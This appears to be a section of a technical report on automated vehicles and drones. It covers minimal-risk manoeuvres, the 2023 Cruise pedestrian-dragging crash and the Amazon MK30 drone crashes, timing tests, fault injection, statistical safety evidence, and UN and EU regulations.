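Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, a minimal-risk manoeuvre can end in the car's own lane, the slowest lane, the hard shoulder, an emergency lane or the area beside the road. The table compares three options for a car at 90 km/h that brakes gently at 2.5 m/s², assuming a lane change takes 5 s.

| Manoeuvre | Time | Distance | What has to work | Main danger |
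|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 10 s | 125 m | Brakes, steering and lane position | A collision from behind |
| Move one lane to the shoulder and stop | 15 s | 250 m | Also side and rear sensors | A collision while changing lanes |
| Slow to 72 km/h and drive to a parking place 2 km away | About 100 s | 2 km | Almost the whole driving system | Another failure on the way |

Pulling over also involves decisions that stopping in lane does not. The car may have to merge either in front of another vehicle or behind it, and accelerating to get ahead could carry it past its planned stopping place.

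Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, chose the manoeuvre according to which parts of the car still worked. An engineering analysis released by Cruise (2024) describes five degraded states. With a minor fault, the car could finish its shift. With a more serious one, it completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. If a fault threatened its ability to drive, the car pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually and avoided places such as junctions. If it lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

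This order makes sense because a car with fewer working parts should attempt less. But the list covers only the car's condition, and the safety of a manoeuvre also depends on the street.

### The 2023 Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The table combines timings from Cruise's published investigation and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

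| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 s before | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s after | The car stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s after | The car starts to pull over and drags her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
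| 5.8 s after | Mismatched wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s after | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

Exponent, the engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to a mistake about where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software located her beside the car and registered a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software determined that it still had to move.

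Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The software did what its designers had specified, but its model of the scene was wrong. A second computer running the same software on the same sensor data would probably have chosen the same manoeuvre.

Koopman stresses that the car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the scene. An attentive driver would have got out or at least kept the car still. Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. Koopman also warns that the term "minimal-risk condition" is misleading, because it describes a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk.

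Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But Koopman points to Exponent's own calculation that the car could have avoided her if it had requested braking 0.78 s before the impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have needed to react instantly or to anticipate the danger from the earlier collision. It took about half a second to react. A quicker reaction might have reduced the speed of the impact, but only a different decision afterwards would have prevented the car from dragging her.

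Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said in its notice that further movement after a crash could cause more injuries or another crash. With the corrected software, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks.

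Staying still has disadvantages too. Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests the criticism may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over quickly. After a collision, though, blocking a lane is usually less harmful than moving a car with a person underneath.

### Emergency responses for drones

A drone's options range from waiting in the air to falling deliberately. Even a hover depends on working motors and a limited battery.

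| Response | What has to work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Motors, stabilization and position estimate | The battery runs down |
| Return to base | Also a safe route and enough energy | Obstacles or a strong headwind |
| Land immediately | Motors, stabilization and height estimate | People or obstacles below |
| Parachute | A parachute with its own trigger and power | Drifting in the wind, or opening too low |
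| Flight termination | A way to cut the motors | A fall at high speed |

When the command link fails, a drone can hover briefly in case the link returns, then fly back to base. If its battery runs low or it loses its position, it has to land where it is. Radio jamming can block the command link and satellite positioning together. The drone then cannot navigate back to base and, without another position sensor, drifts with the wind as it descends.

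The switching rule also applies to energy. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and is 2 km from base needs 200 s to return in still air, but 400 s against a 5 m/s headwind. With 300 s of battery left, it can return only if the air is still. The drone therefore has to keep recalculating the energy it needs to return, and turn back while it still has enough.

A parachute makes a fall much less violent. A 10 kg drone that falls from 60 m hits the ground at up to 34 m/s, with up to about 5,900 joules of energy. A parachute that slows it to 5 m/s reduces that energy to 125 joules. But in an 8 m/s wind, the drone drifts almost 100 m on the way down, perhaps from an empty field to a busy road. If the parachute takes 1.5 s to open, the drone first falls 11 m, so the parachute has to be triggered well above that height.

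Flight termination is a last resort for a drone that is out of control and heading towards people or other aircraft. Cutting the motors while the drone is over an area the operator has cleared keeps the crash inside that area, but cutting them anywhere else is dangerous.

An immediate landing can work well when a drone has only minor damage. In late 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone caught an internet cable while taking off in Waco, Texas. The Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable* reported that the drone landed safely with a damaged propeller and that no one was injured.

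### The MK30 crashes

On 16 December 2024, two other MK30s cut their motors in mid-air and crashed as they came in to land, four minutes apart, at Amazon's test range in Oregon. The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025) reports that they were at heights of 66 m and 56 m when each drone's six propellers lost power. From 66 m, a drone without power hits the ground in less than four seconds.

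The NTSB concluded that a recent software update had caused a wrong altitude reading, which led to the loss of power, according to the record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Accounts differ on whether it rained. Futurism's *Droning On*, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar sensors more easily confused by rain, and The Star described light rain that morning. But according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB found in its final report that there was no rain that day.

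Amazon's MK27 drone, the model before the MK30, reportedly had an independent check on landing. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) cites an unnamed person who said that the MK27 had a lidar and two metal prongs that touchdown pushed in. The software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. The MK30 did not have the prongs. Amazon denies that they would have prevented the crashes, and the NTSB's stated cause does not mention them.

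If the description of the MK27 is correct, a false lidar reading alone could not have made it cut its motors in the air, because both prongs would still have been extended. That makes removing them look like a mistake, although Amazon could have achieved similar protection in other ways. A barometer could have shown that the drone was still tens of metres up, and the software could have rejected a height reading that fell instantly from 66 m to zero.

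The crashes also show why duplicate hardware gives little protection against a faulty update. Both drones had separate motors, batteries and sensors, but failed in the same way within minutes.

### Large neural models with a conventional safety system

Runtime assurance is an obvious candidate for making large neural driving models safer. In the van tests by Huang and colleagues, the plan from one such model was based on an image that was typically 2.26 s old. At 30 km/h, the van travels 19 m in that time. With a simple monitor that checks fresh lidar data every 50 ms, the van would travel only 0.4 m between checks.

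TIER IV and Carnegie Mellon University are working on such a pairing. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reports that their three-year project will combine end-to-end driving models with conventional robotics and safety enforcement. They plan to make the models expose intermediate results that other software can check, and to have the car start a minimal-risk manoeuvre when it meets something unexpected. The first step is a reference vehicle based on Autoware, and they plan early deployments in Tokyo and Pittsburgh.

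Proving that the backup controller and the switching rule work correctly would not guarantee that the whole car is safe. The monitor has to detect obstacles, and it may rely on the same sensors as the neural model or on another network that nobody has verified. The Cruise software correctly carried out a manoeuvre chosen for the wrong kind of impact, and a verified switch would not have prevented that error.

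The monitor also checks only for hazards that its designers have written as rules. A path past a stopped school bus may be free of obstacles and still be illegal and dangerous. Designers can add a rule for school buses, but one reason for using a large model is to handle situations they did not foresee.

The backup may also intervene too often. If 1,000 robotaxis each drive 200 km a day and the monitor rejects the neural model's plan once every 100 km, the fleet makes 2,000 emergency stops a day. Each stop exposes the car to being hit from behind. Developers therefore have to prove that the backup can stop the car, and also measure how often the system makes these stops in ordinary traffic and what happens afterwards.

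## Testing a system that acts in milliseconds

No single test can show that a car or drone always reacts in time, so developers combine several kinds of evidence. A timing model can reveal a design error before anyone builds the vehicle, but its results depend on assumed delays. A road test includes every real source of delay but will probably miss the rarest and longest delays.

| Evidence | What it can show about timing | Main weakness |
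|---|---|---|
| Timing model | Whether a design can meet its deadlines | The assumed delays may be wrong |
| Simulation | How delays affect driving in thousands of situations | It may leave out the real computer's delays |
| Real computer connected to a simulated world | Jitter, overload and missed deadlines | Sensors and brakes are still simulated |
| Closed track or test flight | The delay of the complete vehicle | Few runs, with staged hazards |
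| Public roads | Delays in real traffic | Hazards are rare and nobody can repeat them |
| Monitoring in service | Very rare delays across a whole fleet | People are already exposed to the risk |

### From a warning rule to a timing model

UN Regulation No. 131 requires an emergency braking system to warn the driver at least 0.8 s before it brakes. *Event-Chain Analysis for Automated Driving and ADAS Systems* (Dingler, Rehkop et al., 2025) turns this rule into a timing model of a vehicle approaching a stationary object at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

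The modelled system brakes at the last moment that still lets it stop in time. Its brakes take 0.6 s to build up to a deceleration of 4 m/s², and the vehicle needs 121.4 m to stop. It travels another 24 m in the 0.8 s between the warning and the start of braking, so the warning must come when the object is at least 145.4 m away.

The team then divided the time before braking among the steps from sensor to decision.

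| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The sensor picks up the object | 450 ms |
| Software detects the object | 10 ms |
| Software predicts the vehicle's path | 30 ms |
| Software decides whether to brake | 10 ms |
| **Total** | **500 ms** |

The vehicle travels 15 m in 500 ms, so the team gave the simulated sensor a guaranteed detection range of 136.4 m. Beyond that, the chance of detecting the object fell with distance, to 37% at the maximum range of 160.4 m. Path prediction ran 25 times a second and brake control 100 times. The team simulated many approaches with random variation and compared two scan rates.

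| Sensor scans per second | Warnings less than 0.8 s before braking |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 20% |
| 20 | About 1% |

With 10 scans a second, the vehicle still braked early enough to avoid a collision, but many warnings came late. The sensor was certain to detect the object only at 136.4 m, 9 m past the point where the warning was due. Earlier detection depended on chance, and the vehicle took only half a second to travel from the sensor's maximum range to the warning point. The sensor could make five scans in that time, compared with ten at 20 scans a second.

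Dingler and colleagues call the faster configuration compliant. They argue that real sensors vary, so engineers should treat compliance as a measurable level of quality. But the rule as they state it allows no exceptions, and one warning in 100 was still late. In their model, a sensor that always detected the object from about 150 m would meet the rule every time, even at 10 scans a second.

Doubling the scan rate might also help less on a real vehicle, because an object that reflects poorly can stay hard to detect from one scan to the next. The study does not check the model against measurements from a vehicle. Three of its four authors work for INCHRON, which sells the simulation software they used, and the fourth works for Daimler Truck. The case study is good evidence that a timing model can find a design problem early, but weaker evidence that any real vehicle meets the rule.

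### Simulators that wait for the software

A driving simulator can hide latency completely. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulated world pauses after each step, usually 0.05 s, until the driving software returns a command. A pedestrian crossing the road stands still during the pause, whether the software takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds. Data don't become outdated while the software computes, and no queue builds up.

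CARLA can also run without waiting, but Ji and colleagues warn that it may then lose data or crash. They kept the pauses and measured how long each computation took. The simulator then advanced the simulated world by roughly that time while the car held its previous command.

This changed the results of some driving systems much more than others. VAD, which made about 9.5 decisions a second, scored 31.9 out of 100, compared with 42.4 in the standard test. TCP, a smaller system that made 20 decisions a second, scored about the same in both tests.

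Irregular timing also lowered scores. A third system, UniAD, scored 33.5 when the team fixed its rate at two decisions a second. With its real timing, it averaged 2.3 decisions a second but scored only 30.7. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a few computations that took much longer than average. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) also warns that simulators often assume fixed computing times.

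A simulator that pauses while the driving software computes can therefore lead designers to choose the wrong software. When Ji and colleagues removed the part of UniAD that predicts which areas other road users will occupy, UniAD's score rose by 17%, probably because the rest of the software ran sooner.

The method can still underestimate delays because it rounds computing times down to whole 50 ms steps, so a computation of 130 ms counts as 100 ms. The team also measured computing times on a server with powerful graphics cards, and a car's own computer may be slower.

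### Real computers, test tracks and roads

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's own computer runs the driving software while a second computer simulates the world. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes a test bench in which a workstation sends simulated camera images ten times a second to a small NVIDIA computer, which returns steering, throttle and brake commands 100 times a second. Such a bench can expose jitter and overload that a simulation on a server would miss, if the simulated world keeps moving while the software computes.

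The bench is estimated to cost less than $5,000, while a test car costs more than $50,000. But a simulator sends the images over a network cable, so the test leaves out the delay inside a real camera. It also leaves out the time real brakes need.

Testers can include the brakes in a test by driving a real vehicle in an empty area while its software receives simulated traffic. The test equipment adds its own delays. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that its tracking system updated the vehicle's position every 10 ms and its simulator took 12.5 ms to draw each frame. A car at 20 m/s would travel 0.45 m in the combined 22.5 ms, so testers have to allow for that distance when they measure small clearances.

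On a closed track, testers can measure the whole delay from a real event to a real movement. They might pull a dummy pedestrian into the road and use synchronized clocks to record when it starts to move and when the brake pressure rises. Drone testers can do the same by recording when an obstacle starts to move and when the rotor speed changes. The main limit is the number of runs. If one reaction in 1,000 is dangerously late, testers who do 100 runs have about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

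Testing on public roads adds crowded scenes that nobody thought to stage. Developers can record the sensor data and replay it to new software on the vehicle's computer to compare its delays with those of earlier versions in the same scene. However, the recorded traffic cannot react if the new software drives differently.

Monitoring in service covers far more decisions than any test programme. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and make ten decisions a second, they make 360 million decisions a day. A delay that occurs once in 100 million decisions will appear three or four times a day. The company will notice it only if the cars record how old the sensor data were at each decision. Crash reports would miss almost all of these delays, because most happen when nothing is in the way.

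### Injecting faults on purpose

Testers do not have to wait for rare faults. In fault injection, they create a fault deliberately and measure how the vehicle responds.

| Injected fault | What it imitates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | An overloaded computer | Hold every lidar scan for 200 ms |
| Drop | A congested network | Delete 5% of camera images |
| Freeze | A stuck sensor | Send the same image 20 times |
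| Reorder | Messages that take different routes | Deliver the newer of two scans first |

*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting for an Autonomous Racing Stack* (2025) describes a tool that can delay or repeat values in each type of message separately. Testers run the same scene with and without these faults, then compare collisions, the smallest clearance and the time until a monitor raises the alarm. They need the clearance because a collision count would not show that a car stopped only 5 cm from a pedestrian.

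A fault's effect depends on when it occurs as well as on its size. A frozen image may do no harm on an empty road but cause a crash when another vehicle cuts in. Testers therefore vary when each fault starts and how long it lasts.

#### Lost camera images in a car

Yuan and Kurdahi describe a test bench on which testers dropped a share of the camera images and recorded how often the car completed its manoeuvre.

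| Images dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

Losing one image in ten barely affected a car following another vehicle but made almost half of the overtaking attempts fail. Yuan and Kurdahi suggest that overtaking depends more than following does on consistent information about how other vehicles move. A test programme that included only vehicle following would have missed most of the problem. The success rate is only a rough measure of safety because it counts an overtaking attempt as a failure even when the car abandons it safely.

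Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write such tests, and estimate that this cuts preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours by hand to 10 minutes. Overall, the generated tests correctly ranked the three manoeuvres by sensitivity. But with 10% of images dropped, the car completed 62.3% of overtaking attempts in the generated tests and 54.6% in the hand-made ones. Developers can use generated tests to search for weaknesses, but should be careful about using them to estimate failure rates.

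#### Late commands in a drone

Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, added delays measured on real computers to a simulated drone. The drone used model predictive control, in which software repeatedly searches for the best sequence of commands for the next few moments. A new command was due every 20 ms, but the search sometimes took longer.

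The team recorded the computing times on a desktop computer and a Raspberry Pi 5, then replayed those delays in the simulation for four versions of the controller. The desktop's delays ended the flight early for three of the four versions, and the Raspberry Pi's delays for all four. When the team limited each search to 100 steps, no command in these tests missed its deadline.

The controller could therefore find good commands but could not always deliver them in time. A test that waited for each command would not have revealed the late ones. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so a real drone might tolerate even less delay.

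Communication delays between drones can matter too. *RVC-NMPC* (2025) tests a collision-avoidance method for drones that share their positions by radio, using 100 simulated flights of four drones for each combination of delay and message rate. Collisions rose sharply when messages were more than 100 ms late or arrived fewer than ten times a second.

Testers also have to check that the fault occurred. PX4's *Failure Injection* documents commands that make the autopilot's simulated sensors fail, but warns that PX4 may accept a command for a fault the simulator does not support. The drone then flies normally, and a careless tester might conclude that it survived the fault. The commands also cannot simulate a lost radio link, so testers have to interrupt that link another way.

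### Formal verification and its assumptions

Engineers can formally verify a vehicle's controller as well as its switching logic. They model how the vehicle moves and what the controller does, specify what must never happen, and prove that it cannot happen in any case the model allows.

Suppose a car travels at a constant speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, and its controller checks the gap *d* every *T* seconds. The controller lets the car continue only if:

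*d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*b*)

Otherwise it brakes immediately at *b*. By the same reasoning as for a safe following gap, at every check the car still has room to stop, so it never hits the obstacle.

At 20 m/s, with *b* = 6 m/s² and *T* = 0.1 s, the car may continue if the gap is at least 35.3 m. The table shows how fast it could hit the obstacle if one assumption is wrong.

| What is different in reality | Possible impact speed |
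|---|---|
| The next check comes after 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s | 25 km/h |
| The road allows braking at only 4 m/s² | 42 km/h |
| The sensor overestimates the gap by 3 m | 22 km/h |

The proof is still correct in all three cases, but it no longer applies to the car. Engineers therefore need separate evidence for each assumption. For the 0.1 s limit, they need an upper bound on the reaction time.

Some controllers have safety guarantees that account for delay. *Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (2026) presents a method for drones with more rotors or motors than they need. It divides the work among them while keeping a safety measure, called readiness, above a set minimum. In tests with delays of 2 to 40 ms and up to 4 ms of jitter, readiness stayed above the minimum in all 200 runs. A method that ignored delay let readiness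 fall below the minimum on both test missions, on one of them at a delay of only 5 ms.

With this protection, the drone's force and torque on the more demanding mission differed from the requested values by up to 65% more than with a simpler predictive method. With 4 ms of jitter, the controller also had to use its fallback in 11% of control steps when the delay was 2 ms and in 35% when it was 40 ms. Reducing jitter would therefore improve how the drone flies, even though the guarantee already accounts for jitter.

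Large neural networks are hard to verify because engineers cannot easily write down what a correct detection is for every possible image.

### How many hours without a death

Showing that deaths are rare through testing alone takes a very long time. In the original text of its 2022 regulation, the European Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) for putting automated vehicles on the market. It based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

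If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in *t* hours is:

*P* = e^(−λ*t*)

To be 95% confident that the true death rate is below λ, a company needs to test for long enough that a fleet with a rate of λ would have only a 5% chance of no deaths. Setting *P* to 0.05 gives *t* = 3.0/λ, or 30 million hours for the EU figure. Any death during the test increases the number of hours needed.

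| Deaths during the test | Hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |

A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take 1,000 days to reach 30 million hours. The result would apply only to the software the cars had used and the conditions they had driven in.

The same mathematics limits what small experiments can show. In Weng and Yun's simulations, zero collisions in a setting's twelve runs shows with 95% confidence only that the setting's collision rate was below 22% per run.

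### The robotaxi safety record

Companies can draw conclusions sooner from less severe crashes, because these happen more often. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used police reports to compare the crash rates of Waymo cars with no person at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures for the areas where Waymo drove and for unreported injury crashes.

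Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, and the human figures depend on their adjustments. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and older cars without automatic emergency braking, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. The study covers ordinary streets in a few mostly warm cities, and its results may not hold on motorways or in snow. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since the study ended.

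The record is also too short to establish the death rate. At an assumed average of 15 mph (24 km/h), driving 56.7 million miles takes about 3.8 million hours, an eighth of the time in the calculation above. The record is even weaker evidence about rare timing faults. A car might freeze for half a second once every 1,000 hours and still have a good record, because the road ahead would usually be clear during the freeze.

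### Why updates weaken old evidence

All 30 million hours would have to come from software with the same risk, but companies often change their software. If the fleet of 3,000 cars receives an update every month, each version drives 900,000 hours. With no deaths in that time, the company could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 33 times the EU figure.

A software update can change a system's timing even if every decision stays the same. A more accurate detection network might take 90 ms instead of 60 ms and delay the programs that share its graphics chip. An update can also introduce errors unrelated to timing, as in the 2024 Amazon drone crashes.

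Some test results remain valid after a software update. If an update changes only the planning software, earlier track tests of the brakes still apply, but measurements of the total delay do not, because the new planner may be slower. Developers can repeat those measurements on the vehicle's computer and rerun the fault-injection tests before release.

Developers can then send the update to a few cars before the rest. Thirty cars driving ten hours a day at ten decisions a second make 10.8 million decisions a day, enough to find a delay that occurs once in a million decisions. Those 300 hours of driving provide almost no information about the rate of deaths, so a gradual release is a better test of timing than of overall safety.

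### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects each claim to the evidence for it and to the assumptions on which that evidence depends. The timing part of a car's safety case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The car normally reacts within 0.5 s | Timing analysis and measurements on its computer | A more crowded scene than any in the tests |
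| A monitor detects late results within 0.1 s | Fault injection | A wrong clock |
| The backup can then stop the car safely | Proof of the switching rule and track tests | A slippery road |
| These conditions hold in service | Fleet monitoring | A fault that the cars do not record |

A safety case can support a very low rate of deaths without 30 million hours of driving. Suppose the main software is dangerously late once in 1,000 hours, the backup fails once in 10,000 attempts, and one in ten of those failures kills someone. The rate of deaths from this cause is:

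10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

That is a tenth of the EU figure, which leaves room for other causes. To support the first number with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerously late result. For the second, it needs about 30,000 tests in which the backup never fails. Yuan and Kurdahi assume that each test on their bench takes 12 minutes, and at that rate ten benches could finish in 25 days. The third number would have to come from crash data.

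The multiplication is valid only if the backup fails no more often when the main software is late than at other times. If the overload that delays the main software also disables the backup in 1% of cases, the combined failure rate rises to 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the EU figure. The 30,000 tests must therefore include overloaded computers, failing power supplies and other faults that could affect both systems.

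Developers who use simulation as evidence need to show that the simulation is credible. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from the United Nations body that develops vehicle rules, includes a framework for judging this. To check timing, a developer could run the same scenes in the simulator and on a track, then compare the delays and stopping distances. If the car needs 3 m more to stop on the track, the developer has to explain the difference before relying on the simulator for scenes that are too dangerous to stage.

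A safety case also has to change when new evidence contradicts it. If monitoring shows that the main software is dangerously late once every 100 hours instead of once every 1,000, the estimated rate of deaths rises tenfold, to the full EU figure. The company then has to fix the fault, or limit where and how fast the cars drive until it does.

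## Requirements for road vehicles

Regulators can set numerical requirements for every automated vehicle, such as a minimum time for the driver to take over. They can also require each manufacturer to present a safety case, and then judge its argument and evidence. UN Regulation No. 157, whose first version dates from 2021, relies more on numerical requirements, while the UN rules of June 2026 rely more on the safety case. None of the main rules appears to limit software latency directly, but some limit it indirectly through requirements on the vehicle's behaviour.

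### Ten seconds for the driver

Under Regulation No. 157, an automated lane keeping system must check itself for failures continuously. It must also confirm that its sensors still reach the distance the manufacturer declared, for example by detecting at least one object that far away after the car starts. If a failure means the system can no longer meet the regulation, it must immediately issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The United Nations text sets this timetable:

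| Time after the demand begins | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Warn the driver by sight and by sound or vibration, and keep driving |
| By 4 s | Strengthen the warning, with vibration if the car is moving |
| 10 s or later | Begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It must stop the car in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. After stopping, the car must stay there until a person moves it.

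The ten seconds are useful only if the car can still drive itself. At 130 km/h it travels 361 m in that time, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 9 s and 163 m. After an ordinary failure, the system therefore has to keep control for at least 19 s, which is more than 600 cycles of a 30 ms control loop.

If the driver falls unconscious, the car drives without an available driver for longer. The system must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a head movement, in the last 30 s. If it has not, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 s it issues a transition demand. If each step takes as long as the rules allow and the manoeuvre starts after ten more seconds, the car drives for 55 s, or almost 2 km at 130 km/h, before it begins to brake.

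The timetable starts when the system detects a failure. The regulation requires continuous checks but sets no time limit for finding a fault. If a sensor freezes and the system takes 2 s to detect this, a car at 130 km/h travels 72 m on old data before the timetable starts. The general duty to avoid preventable collisions still applies during those 2 s, but an authority would have to judge the detection time from the manufacturer's evidence.

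### Failures that cannot wait

After a severe failure, the system may begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre at once and may brake harder than 4 m/s². Severe failures are failures of the vehicle, such as a loss of power or brakes, and very unlikely failures of essential parts of the driving system, such as its control computer. A single failed sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes driving unsafe.

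A rough calculation shows why these exceptions are necessary. Suppose a car's main computer fails at 130 km/h, and a backup steers by dead reckoning with a gyroscope error of 0.1 degrees per second. A car of ordinary width has about 0.8 m of room on each side within its lane.

| Response | Sideways drift |
|---|---|
| Keep driving at 130 km/h for 10 s | 3.2 m by the end of the 10 s |
| Brake immediately at 4 m/s² | 0.9 m by the time the car stops |
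| Brake immediately at 6 m/s² | 0.4 m by the time the car stops |

In this example, the car would go well out of its lane if it waited ten seconds for the driver, and slightly over the line even if it braked at the normal limit, so it would have to brake harder to stay in its lane.

The manufacturer declares which failures will trigger an immediate manoeuvre. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system may no longer meet its requirements after such a failure, though the system should still try to hand control back safely. The fixed timetable therefore applies to ordinary failures, and the authority has to assess the manufacturer's own plan for the most dangerous ones.

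### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles, which cannot rely on a driver to take over. It applies to vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

The ADS must diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If a fault has little effect, the ADS must respond safely but may continue driving. If a failure prevents it from performing that task, it must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre and stop in the safest possible place. Like Regulation No. 157, the regulation sets an aim of keeping deceleration to no more than 4 m/s², which a severe failure can override. If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must allow for their remaining performance.

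Remote staff may not drive the vehicle. They can confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary, or request that the ADS move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h after an emergency stop. Tesla's practice of letting remote staff drive a car at up to 16 km/h as a last resort would not meet these requirements.

After a crash, the ADS must aim to stop and carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It can resume normal operation only when its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that it is safe. These requirements would probably not have prevented the 2023 Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian, because the car pulled over as designed and a self-check would have found no fault. The regulation's general duty to protect human life would apply, but it does not specifically require a check for people under the car before it moves.

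The ADS also has to record 17 kinds of event, including failures, emergency braking and the start of a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second, but the record must show the order of events that have the same timestamp. In the Tempe crash, the software went from planning to steer around the woman to planning to brake in 1.3 s. A record that meets the minimum standard could show which plan came first, but not reliably how much time passed between them.

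### Automated parking without a production limit

The EU originally let manufacturers register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit only for automated valet parking, so a company that wanted 3,000 robotaxis of one type would still need two years to register them.

The parking rules set a strict requirement but let designers decide how quickly the system reacts. A parking system may drive at up to 30 km/h, and it must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, including those that cut in or cross. The manufacturer chooses a maximum speed and a safety distance to suit the car park. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 10 m to stop from 30 km/h and 2 m from 10 km/h. The manufacturer can therefore meet the requirement by making the software react faster or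 by lowering the car's maximum speed.

No car can avoid every collision. Even with no delay in braking, a car at 30 km/h needs almost 6 m to stop, so it would hit a child who ran out 3 m ahead. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests, and so in practice decides which collisions a car should be able to avoid.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*), the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related texts for automated driving systems in general. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a separate agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

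The rules require an ADS to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The manufacturer has four main duties:

| Duty | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Maintain audited procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulations are credible |
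| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk |
| Monitoring and reporting | Track how the vehicles perform in service and report to the authorities |

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

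#### Faults and fallback

The final amendments to the global regulation changed a paragraph on how an automated driving system responds to failures. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the paragraph requires a description of the response, which may include fallback operation, backup parts, different kinds of system doing the same job, or switching off automated functions. The manufacturer can choose among these but must justify the choice in the safety case.

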